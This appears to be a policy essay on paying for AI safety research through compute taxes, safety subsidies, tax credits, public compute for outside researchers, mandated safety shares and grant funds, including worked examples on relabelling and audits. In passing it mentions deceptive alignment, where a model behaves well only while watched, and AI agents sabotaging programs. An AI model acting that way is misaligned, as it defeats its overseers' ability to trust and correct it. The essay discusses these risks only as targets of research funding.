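A tax on all compute makes every use more expensive, while a subsidy for safety compute makes safety cheaper relative to everything else. Companies respond to a tax by switching to something untaxed. Faivre and Cen point out that a levy on electricity use rewards companies for using less, while one on reserved capacity rewards steadier demand. But a uniform chip tax gives a developer no reason to switch from capability research to safety, because both need the same chips.

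In a simple example, a developer has a fixed budget of $100 and Cobb-Douglas preferences, meaning it spends a constant share on each use whatever the prices. If it spends 5% on safety compute and a unit of compute costs $1, it buys 5 units for safety and 95 for everything else, a ratio of 1:19.

With a 5% tax, every unit costs $1.05. The developer still spends $5 on safety and $95 on other uses, so it buys 5/1.05 = 4.76 units and 95/1.05 = 90.48 units. Both fall by 4.8%, and the ratio of safety to other uses is still 1:19.

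Now the government also pays half the taxed price of safety compute. The developer pays $0.525 per unit, so its $5 buys 9.52 units, 90% more than before the tax. Other compute is still down by 4.8%, and the ratio of safety to other compute has doubled to 2:19.

The tax pays for the subsidy exactly. The developer buys 9.52 + 90.48 = 100 units, and a tax of 5 cents on each raises $5. The subsidy costs 9.52 × $0.525, which is also $5. In general, the tax rate that balances the books is

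tax rate = safety share × subsidy rate / (1 − subsidy rate)

This example assumes that everything the developer labels as safety research is safety research, and that chip prices, the developer's total budget and its 5% share stay constant.

The 5% figure may be a little high. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research used between half and three quarters of Anthropic's total compute, safety's share of the total was 3% to 4.5%. A 50% subsidy would then need a tax of 3% to 4.5%, and would add correspondingly less safety compute.

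Assuming a fixed budget is reasonable for the part of a developer's spending that depends on its sales. Gan cites estimates that short-run demand for AI tokens has a price elasticity just above one, so customers spend nearly the same amount when the price rises. But much of a developer's money comes from investors. A developer that could raise its budget from $100 to $104.75 to cover the tax would keep all 95 units of other compute. The subsidy would still work, but the tax would not slow the developer.

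The constant 5% share is harder to defend. If developers in the race model received a 50% discount on safety compute, they would probably offset some of the improvement in safety by spending less on it. With α and β at 0.5, θ at 1, a loss from disaster equal to the value of the prize, and an initial safety share of 5%, the ratio of safety to performance compute rises by 58% instead of doubling. The chance of disaster falls from 1.66% to 1.32%, whereas a uniform tax on its own would leave it at 1.66%. The low starting risk follows from these illustrative parameters and is not a forecast.

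The government could instead spend the revenue on compute for researchers outside the company. In the simple example, the taxed developer buys 4.76 units for safety, and if the government's purchases are exempt from the tax, the $4.76 it collects buys another 4.76. The total is 9.52 units, the same as with the subsidy. The choice between a subsidy and grants therefore depends less on the amount of compute than on who has access to the best models and who is free to publish unfavourable findings about them.

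### When the number of chips is fixed

During a chip shortage, buying compute for safety leaves that much less for other buyers. The next table repeats the example with only 100 units available, sold at the market-clearing price.

| Policy | Safety and other compute, constant price | Safety and other compute, fixed supply | Seller's price, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 and 95.0 | 5.0 and 95.0 | $1.00 |
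| 5% tax, revenue not spent on chips | 4.8 and 90.5 | 5.0 and 95.0 | $0.95 |
| 50% subsidy paid from other taxes | 10.0 and 95.0 | 9.5 and 90.5 | $1.05 |
| Both | 9.5 and 90.5 | 9.5 and 90.5 | $1.00 |

With fixed supply, the tax alone lowers the price sellers receive but doesn't change how chips are used. The subsidy alone moves 4.5 units from other uses to safety, as the combined scheme does, but it also raises the price by 5%, so the $5 that taxpayers provide goes to the chip makers. Adding the tax prevents this transfer, which is a better argument for a chip tax in a shortage than any effect on the speed of AI development.

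Heavier subsidies need much higher taxes. Without a tax, they would raise chip prices by the same percentages.

| Subsidy on safety compute | Tax that pays for it | Safety compute | Other compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7% | 6.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5 | 90.5 |
| 75% | 15% | 17.4 | 82.6 |
| 90% | 45% | 34.5 | 65.5 |

At 90%, more than a third of all compute would go to safety, and buyers of other compute would pay ten times as much per unit as buyers of safety compute. Companies would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. The subsidy would also have to cover every safety researcher in the market, because those without it would face higher prices. A university group renting chips without the subsidy would get 31% less compute for its money if it bore the whole of a 45% tax or price rise.

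In the example, all other uses shrink by the same percentage, but cutting some uses improves safety more than cutting others. Gan's paper on allocation starts with 50% of a lab's compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Taking compute from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for them. Taking it from customers worsens their service now without delaying those models. At one allocation in the paper, a unit of compute moved from capability research to safety cuts the hazard 25% more than a unit moved from customers.

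Delay also harms customers, so taking compute from research is not always the less harmful option. It becomes less harmful when research uses more than about 64% of compute. Anthropic may be above that level. Its accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers, though these included free users and internal use. A general tax-and-subsidy scheme lets the developer choose where to take the compute from, and the developer will probably protect the research that keeps it ahead of its rivals.

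### How much risk the extra compute removes

Safety grows more slowly than the compute spent on it. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because it comes from watching models in use, and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Under these assumptions, doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by about a fifth.

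Labs may also use the improvement to go faster. In Gan's race model, each of three labs bears only part of the danger its speed creates but gets the full benefit of a better chance at the prize. Gan raises every lab's safety share by rule and lets the labs choose how much compute to put into capability research.

| Safety share | Racing labs' research share | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance with a common limit on research |
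|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The 50% subsidy would raise a developer's safety share from 5% to 9.5%, so the row for 10% roughly shows its effect in this scenario. Gan's other results imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 65% if the labs had not sped up, so the speed-up cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction. A shared limit on research would reduce the danger far more than any of these safety shares, though a limit that low would stretch 18 months of development to nearly six years.

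The race model probably overstates the labs' freedom to speed up, because its labs earn no income from customers. They can therefore take compute away from customers without losing revenue that a real company would soon need.

Compute for safety research also reduces risk more if it is used early. In Gan's allocation paper, giving safety a constant 14.8% of compute, all of it taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The best schedule with the same loss to customers lowers it to 51%, by starting with more than a third of compute in safety and shrinking that share to 5% halfway through. Starting high helps because early findings protect against everything that comes later, and because compute is less valuable to customers while models are weaker. A subsidy could likewise start high and fall on a published schedule.

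Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, or about $35 trillion for 350 million Americans. A 5% tax on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise $16.7 billion in a year if sales and prices did not change. At that value, the revenue would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one in 200,000.

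In most of the cases Jones considers, the model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States. But the result depends on how effective the spending is, the least certain number in the calculation. Nearly any safety project looks worthwhile on this test, so the test is more useful for deciding whether to have a budget than for choosing what to fund.

### Safety findings that anyone can use

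In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer's safety spending protects only its own system. Published research makes every developer's safety work more productive, which raises A for all of them. With the illustrative parameters used above, doubling A lowers the chance of disaster from 1.66% to 1.06%. The chance would have fallen to 0.84% if the developers had kept their old split, but they respond by cutting the ratio of safety to performance compute by more than a third, so part of the benefit goes to performance.

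Companies have too little reason to pay for such research themselves, even for everyday safety problems. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. A safer model saves the agencies money, but the supplier recovers only part of that saving through its fees, so it may invest too little in safety. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, where most of the benefit of prevention would go to people who are not customers.

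Most of these calculations ignore that many safety findings also speed up capability research. In the race model, a finding that raises both A and B makes developers safer only if the percentage gain in A is more than about θ times the gain in B. If θ is 1, a training method that makes both safety work and performance work 10% more productive does not change the risk. If θ is 2, the same method increases it. When choosing between two projects that are equally useful for safety, a fund should therefore prefer the one that is less useful for building stronger models, such as a test for hidden sabotage over a general method for following instructions.

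Safety progress can also speed up capabilities by removing a reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose systems can get ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. In the cooperative pattern they describe, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety research, but race if they are further ahead. If a public programme sped up safety research, the research would catch up sooner, so the pauses would probably be shorter and more capable systems would arrive earlier. That could be good, since people would get the benefits of AI earlier at a similar level of risk, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted the tax to slow development.

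All of these models treat compute as the main input to safety research, but many teams are short of experienced people rather than compute. If a developer's safety team has only enough staff to use 5 units of compute, it will run the same experiments at half price, and the developer will spend the saving on other compute. A tax that raised just enough to fund the subsidy would take back that saving, so the developer would still use 5 units for safety and 95 for everything else.

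## Schemes for steering compute and research towards safety

A government with chip-tax revenue could give it to AI developers as tax credits, spend it on computing time for outside researchers, or put it into a grant fund. It could also order developers to reserve part of their compute for safety, which would cost the government almost nothing. With any of these, companies may collect money or praise for work they were going to do anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the share of subsidised work that would not have happened without the subsidy. Companies may also relabel ordinary research as safety research to collect the subsidy.

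### A tax credit for safety research

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a 25% tax credit on safety research. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a publicly available policy for handling the risks of more capable models. The eight qualifying areas include alignment and protection against attacks, but also fairness and how people work with AI. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios reported that the group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, but Congress passed the package in July without it.

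Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of an imaginary developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. An ordinary 25% tax credit would take $10 million off Matrix's tax bill, which is $210 million at the 21% corporate rate. But Haykel describes the $10 million as income on which Matrix would pay no tax, which would save it only $2.1 million. Congress could also limit the 25% to the increase in qualifying spending over the previous year.

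| How the 25% works | Matrix's saving if it spent $30 million last year | Saving if it spent $39 million last year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on all qualifying spending | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tax exemption for the same amount | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Credit on the increase only | $2.5 million | $0.25 million |

A credit on all spending could be very wasteful. If Matrix spent $39 million last year and $40 million this year, the government would pay $10 million for $1 million of new research. Matrix could also keep its average at $40 million by alternating between $20 million one year and $60 million the next, and collect $15 million every second year without doing any extra research.

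Paying only on the increase would cost less, though Matrix could still collect $10 million every second year by alternating in the same way. It would also give a company whose safety budget grows every year very little incentive to spend more. If Matrix were such a company and spent an extra $1 million this year, it would get $250,000 more now but $250,000 less next year, because next year's baseline would be $1 million higher. The credit would amount to an interest-free one-year loan of $250,000, worth about $12,000 at an interest rate of 5%.

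Congress made this mistake with the general research credit of 1981, which also paid 25% on spending above a moving baseline, usually the company's average over the previous three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), critics complained that each increase in spending raised the baseline for the next three years, and in 1989 Congress tied the baseline to a company's sales instead. Other rules have since undone most of the credit's targeting of new research. It is now worth 8.2% of extra research spending on average, and it rewards new research no better than a flat credit would.

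A baseline for AI safety could be a fixed percentage of each developer's total research spending. If the baseline were 5%, a developer that spent $1 billion on research, including $70 million on safety, would get 25% of the $20 million above the baseline, or $5 million. Spending an extra $1 million a year on safety would earn it almost $250,000 more each year.

A credit buys more new research if companies respond strongly to its cost. The Congressional Research Service reports that older studies found a 1% fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1%, while recent ones found 2% to 4%. If spending rises by 1%, a 25% credit on all spending would raise Matrix's research from $40 million to $53.3 million and cost the government $13.3 million, so each public dollar would buy one dollar of extra research. If it rises by 2%, each would buy $1.75. But those studies cover research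 that companies mostly hope to sell. If spending on safety research rises by only 0.5%, each public dollar would buy about 54 cents of extra research.

An ordinary tax credit would be worth nothing for now to many of the companies that do the research, because they have no tax bill to reduce. Ramzanali noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits to profitable ones.

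A credit for safety would also need its own rules for compute. The general research credit covers researchers' pay and rented computer time, but usually not equipment that a company buys. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* describes a dispute over whether the credit should cover computers that a company rents for its exclusive use. The Treasury wants to stop companies from claiming the credit for renting back their own machines, while the article argues that reserving capacity in a cloud provider's data centre is not the same as owning it. A safety credit could pay per hour of chip use, whoever owns the chip.

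Much of the money would go to existing work. Anthropic estimated that safety used 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. At that share, a full year of safety compute would cost about $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. A 25% credit on that amount would pay Anthropic $220 million to $330 million a year, provided only that its spending kept rising, as it almost certainly will.

### Rewards for customers and penalties for unsafe developers

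Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose a research credit as part of a larger scheme that would also give tax breaks to customers who buy secure AI products and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They present the scheme as a way to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which may appeal to politicians who fear losing a race with China.

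The research credit is modeled on the one Congress created in 1983 for drugs that treat rare diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. He argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed what they spent it on. A safety credit could likewise sway a research director deciding which team gets the next group of chips.

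The comparison is encouraging but too favorable. The same 1983 law also gave companies seven years without competition for each approved drug, so the credit alone doesn't explain the results. A regulator also decides whether each drug is safe and works. Even so, critics have long accused companies of dividing common diseases into small groups of patients to qualify.

The customers' credit would resemble tax breaks for efficient fridges or electric cars. In Arbel's example, a business that bought tokens from a certified model would get 10% of the price back. The credit would also reward foreign developers that met the standard, so it could reach companies that American law otherwise can't. But its cost would grow with sales, and on $50 billion of certified tokens it would be $5 billion, more than a 1% chip tax raises. If every leading model were certified, the government would be subsidizing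 purchases that customers already make.

Arbel wants the certificate to cover resistance to attacks and to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well only because it is being watched. Testers can measure resistance to attacks quite well, but nobody can yet certify that a model isn't deceptively aligned. The certificate would therefore have to start with ordinary security and reliability, which customers already have some reason to pay for.

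An earlier draft of the scheme, described in a review on TaxProf Blog, also includes a surcharge for developers that cause foreseeable harm. Without the surcharge, taking back credits would penalize only developers that had claimed them. A developer that had claimed $10 million a year for five years would owe $50 million after a serious accident, while a rival that had done no safety research would owe nothing. The threat of penalties could also discourage companies from reporting accidents. A research fund that relied on penalties would receive money only after something had gone wrong, so a chip tax would be a much steadier source.

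### Computing time for outside researchers

A government can provide compute to independent researchers instead of paying developers. The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in 2024 with computing and software from public laboratories and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers and teachers in the United States apply by describing their project. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's first priorities, alongside uses in health care and the environment, but the scheme supports all kinds of AI research.

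Congress approved $30 million for NAIRR for the 2026 fiscal year. CNAS compares this with about $690 billion of investment by the largest cloud companies, or roughly $23,000 for every public dollar. Anthropic spends $30 million on compute and infrastructure about every nine hours. CNAS warns that researchers "risk being priced out" as the shortage keeps prices high, and wants Congress to give NAIRR much more. A 1% chip tax would raise 110 times NAIRR's current budget.

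Britain has built more of its own capacity. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened fully in 2025, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. Researchers apply for time on them, and the government promised the AI Security Institute priority access when it set the institute up. Researchers in medicine, climate science and many other fields also use the machines.

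A fifth of Isambard-AI would give safety research about 1,090 chips, or fewer than two for each of the 600 technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. That is still a lot for small experiments. The agents that worked on known faults in language models tried about 150 methods per fault, each taking half an hour on one chip, or 75 chip-hours in total. In principle, 1,090 chips could run nearly 350 such searches a day, though they could not train anything close to a leading model.

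In a shortage, a grant of computing time protects researchers from rising prices, which a cash grant does not. Suppose a university group gets $60,000 for an experiment that needs 30,000 chip-hours. If the price rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the group can afford only 20,000 hours. With a grant of 30,000 hours on a public machine, it could still finish the experiment. The government would take on the price risk instead, along with the risk that its machines will be out of date in four years.

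A public cluster also leaves much less room for relabelling than a subsidy for developers, because a small safety group has no capability programme whose costs it could pass off as safety spending. University applicants might still exaggerate their projects' relevance to safety to get compute reserved for it. The bigger limitation is access to models. An outsider with 1,000 chips and an open model may learn less about the most capable systems than an insider with 100 chips and access to those systems.

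### Requiring a share of compute

The best-known promise of a fixed share is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its safety team, Superalignment, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never came close to getting 20%. The company gave it an ordinary budget, reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips.

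The team, which had about 25 people at the end, did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had stopped its more ambitious work. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Arbel puts the team's actual share of compute at 1% to 2%.

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. According to one source, it could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and the rest at the end. The promise also covered only compute "secured to date", not chips bought later, so OpenAI could have kept it in full and still given almost all of its compute to other work. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in 2023 and tripled its stock each year, reaching 2,700 units by the fourth year. If the team got 20 of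 the original units every year, its share in the fourth year would be 0.7%, and if it got 5 units a year, 0.2%.

A legal requirement would therefore have to specify both the percentage and the total it applies to, such as all chip-hours used for research in each quarter. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times the 6% that Anthropic reported for its research compute.

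If laboratories had to devote a third of their research compute to safety, one with 6 units in safety research and 94 in capability research could comply by raising safety to 47 units without changing capability research, or by cutting capability research to 12 units. It could also relabel 27.3 units of capability research as safety research without changing the work itself. Relabelling costs nothing, so a required share creates an even stronger reason to relabel than a subsidy does.

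Companies could also struggle to use so much compute well. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A fifth of that is $10 billion, more than five times what donors and governments are committing to the whole AI safety field this year. Even with 300 safety researchers, OpenAI would need to find a use for $33 million of compute per person. Automated research might use some of it, but the required share for safety should start well below a third and rise as safety teams grow.

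California and the European Union require large developers to document how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither sets a minimum share for safety research or requires companies to publish a safety budget. Companies' voluntary disclosures are patchy, and Anthropic's figure covers a single week.

Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected the titles and dates of companies' research and used a language model to judge how likely each item was to be about safety. This shows roughly what companies choose to publish. It would be useless as a legal test, because a company could raise its measured share of safety research by splitting one safety paper into three.

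Even an honest company would find some spending hard to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending, it would cost $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists this kind of monitoring alongside alignment research and better security for its research systems.

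Monitoring may prevent more harm this year than a billion dollars of research, but it produces few findings others can use. If monitoring counted towards a required safety share, a developer could meet much of the requirement without starting any research, but excluding it might lead developers to cut back on monitoring. The simplest solution is to require monitoring separately and count only research towards the share.

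### Grants from an independent fund

An independent fund would pay researchers directly, most of them outside the companies. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that government research in general, or at least the non-defence part, brings society higher returns than private research, which is some evidence for this approach. A fund can choose projects whose results help everyone, while a company that gets a credit still chooses projects for their private value. A fund should also support more research that would not otherwise happen, since a university group usually cannot run a large experiment without a grant, although private donors may cut back in response.

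The difficult decision is who chooses the projects. Ministers would be tempted to favour their own regions and popular topics. Developers know the most about their models but have a stake in which problems receive attention. Safety researchers know the field, but it is so small that they would often be judging their friends. A board could set priorities and budgets. An official outside the ministries could appoint its members, as the head of the Government Accountability Office does for the medical research institute described earlier. Panels that included specialists from computer security, statistics and aviation safety could rank the applications.

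AI companies can influence such a fund without giving it any money. They decide who gets access to their best models, they offer the best-paid jobs, and many of the most experienced safety researchers own shares in them. Banning every adviser who owns AI shares would exclude many knowledgeable people. A more practical policy would require the fund's board members and staff to sell their AI shares, and would let company researchers comment on applications but not vote on them.

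OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes an arrangement under which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and its safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the timing of publication. A public fund could use similar rules, but should write them itself. A company should have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to fix a flaw before researchers publish it, but no right to stop publication. If a developer could withdraw access from a grantee whose results it disliked, other grantees would soon soften their criticism.

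### Research that is both safety and capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the classic case. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method made models less likely to produce harmful text and also made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people.

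Newer work has the same double use. Software that catches an AI agent sabotaging a program will also catch accidental bugs, so customers will pay for it. Developers can use a good test of whether a model can break into computers to decide what to train next. The methods that agents found for supervising a stronger model with a weaker one could help companies train on cheap, inaccurate labels. A system that automates safety research could probably automate a lot of capability research too.

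Safety benchmarks can't reliably show whether a developer has invested in safety. Arbel mentions studies in which scores on these benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability, so a developer could improve its score by training a larger model without spending anything on safety.

Accounting makes this worse, because one training run often serves several purposes. Suppose a run costs $100 million, and 5% of its examples teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer could claim $5 million, in proportion to the examples. It could also claim much more, arguing that the refusals work only in a fully trained model. Or it could claim only the extra cost of adding those examples, which might be close to zero. All three claims would be honest, but a sensible law would allow only the extra cost, since the developer would have paid for the rest anyway.

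Arbel takes the problem seriously but doubts that companies would cheat much. He argues that they already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research would make no economic sense and could damage their reputations. But a company can relabel its work without diverting anything, by doing the research it had already planned and describing it as safety research on the tax form.

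### How much companies relabel

The best evidence comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that lowers a company's tax rate to 15% if it spends at least a certain share of its sales on research. From 2008 the normal rate was 25%, and the threshold was 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. A large company with $100 million in sales, $10 million in profit and $2.9 million of research spending could therefore save about $1 million in tax by reporting another $100,000 of research.

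The economists found in companies' tax returns that many firms reported research spending just above the threshold. Data from companies that had no reason to aim for it before 2008 helped show that the tax cut was responsible. In 2011, the programme raised reported research spending by 25% at large firms, 17% at medium-sized firms and 10% at small ones.

Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, as they would if companies had relabelled ordinary office costs as research. They then fitted a model in which companies could reach the threshold by doing real research or by relabelling, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. That estimate depends on the model, but the drop in other expenses appears directly in the data.

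AI developers might relabel less than this, because there are few of them and journalists watch them closely. They might also relabel more, because a tax inspector can tell research from unrelated spending but may need an expert to tell alignment training from ordinary training.

Relabelling would be expensive in the tax-and-subsidy scheme from the economic models, where a 5% tax on all compute pays for a 50% subsidy on safety compute. The developer in those models has $100 and spends $5 of it on safety. Suppose it also claims the subsidy on a tenth of its ordinary compute, and let P be the price of a unit including tax. Safety compute costs P/2 per unit, so $5 buys 10/P units. The other $95 buys 100/P units at an average price of 0.95P, because a tenth of them are half price. Those relabelled units come to 10/P.

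cost of subsidy = 0.5P × (10/P + 10/P) = $10

Without relabelling the subsidy cost $5. The developer still buys 100 units in total, so the tax has to rise from 5% to 10%.

| Ordinary compute relabelled | Tax needed | Real safety compute | Subsidy going to relabelled work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9.5 units | none |
| 5% | 7.4% | 9.3 units | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1 units | 50% |
| 20% | 15.6% | 8.7 units | 68% |
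| 50% | 36.7% | 7.3 units | 86% |
| 100% | 100% | 5.0 units | 95% |

Real safety compute falls slowly because the developers who relabel get most of the higher tax back. Developers who don't relabel bear the cost. An honest developer paying the 10% tax could buy 86.4 units of ordinary compute, while a rival that relabelled a tenth would get 90.9. The honest developer would be about 5% behind in a race, which would give it a reason to relabel too.

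If the government kept the tax at 5%, it could afford a subsidy of only about 30%. Real safety compute would then rise from 5 units to 6.8 instead of 9.5. But if relabelled work made up 24.2% of claims, as in China, the 50% subsidy would need a tax of 6.6%, and the scheme could still work.

Relabelling also reduces additionality. In this example, the share of subsidised compute that is new safety work falls from nearly half to less than a quarter when developers relabel a tenth of their ordinary compute.

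### Checking the claims

The publication requirement in the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan would help other researchers and expose the emptiest claims, but it would not show what the work cost. A company could publish a good paper based on $1 million of experiments and claim $50 million of compute. Claimants should report the chip-hours behind each result so that other researchers can spot implausible figures. The requirement also needs exceptions, because publishing a method for breaking a model's safeguards could help criminals. An inspector with access to the full version could check those cases.

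Usage records are better evidence of cost. Data-centre software already logs which job ran on which chips and for how long. A job that used eight chips for a day took 192 chip-hours, so a claim for 2,000 would be easy to catch. The logs would also stop companies from claiming for reserved chips that sat idle. But a log cannot show why somebody ran a job. Developers could make a job's purpose easier to check by running subsidised work on a separate group of chips, with its own staff list and budget.

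Auditors have to judge the purpose. An audit deters false claims if

penalty > false gain × (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance of detection, and a company that gets caught pays the penalty on top of returning the money. A developer that relabels $10 million of compute under a 50% subsidy gains $5 million. If auditors would catch it half the time, a penalty of just over $5 million is enough. If they would catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

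Relabelling is easier to detect when there are few companies to check. Chen and colleagues found that when relabelling was common, China's threshold could get more real research for the money than an ordinary credit, because officials could concentrate on the firms that applied. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a government could audit them all thoroughly without a threshold. If it paid out $1 billion a year in subsidies, 2% of that ($20 million) would pay for an audit office of about 40 specialists at $500,000 each.

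If payment depends on verified results rather than spending, companies gain nothing by relabelling other spending as safety research. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* describes a subsidy that developers receive only if an auditor finds that they have reached a safety target. Giving money to whichever developer looks safest today could instead lead the winner to relax and its rivals to take more risks.

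A prize for reaching a target can still pay for progress that would have happened anyway. If models detect 90% of planted sabotage this year and would improve by four points a year without a subsidy, a prize for reaching 94% next year produces no extra progress. The fund would have to set the target at about 97% and use hidden tests that the company hasn't trained on. It should also compare models of similar ability, so that a developer can't win just by building a bigger one.

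Paying for results, like offering a prize, works only where somebody can write a test for the result. A government could pay developers for results they can demonstrate and give most of the money for open-ended research to outside groups, which have no capability research to relabel as safety work.
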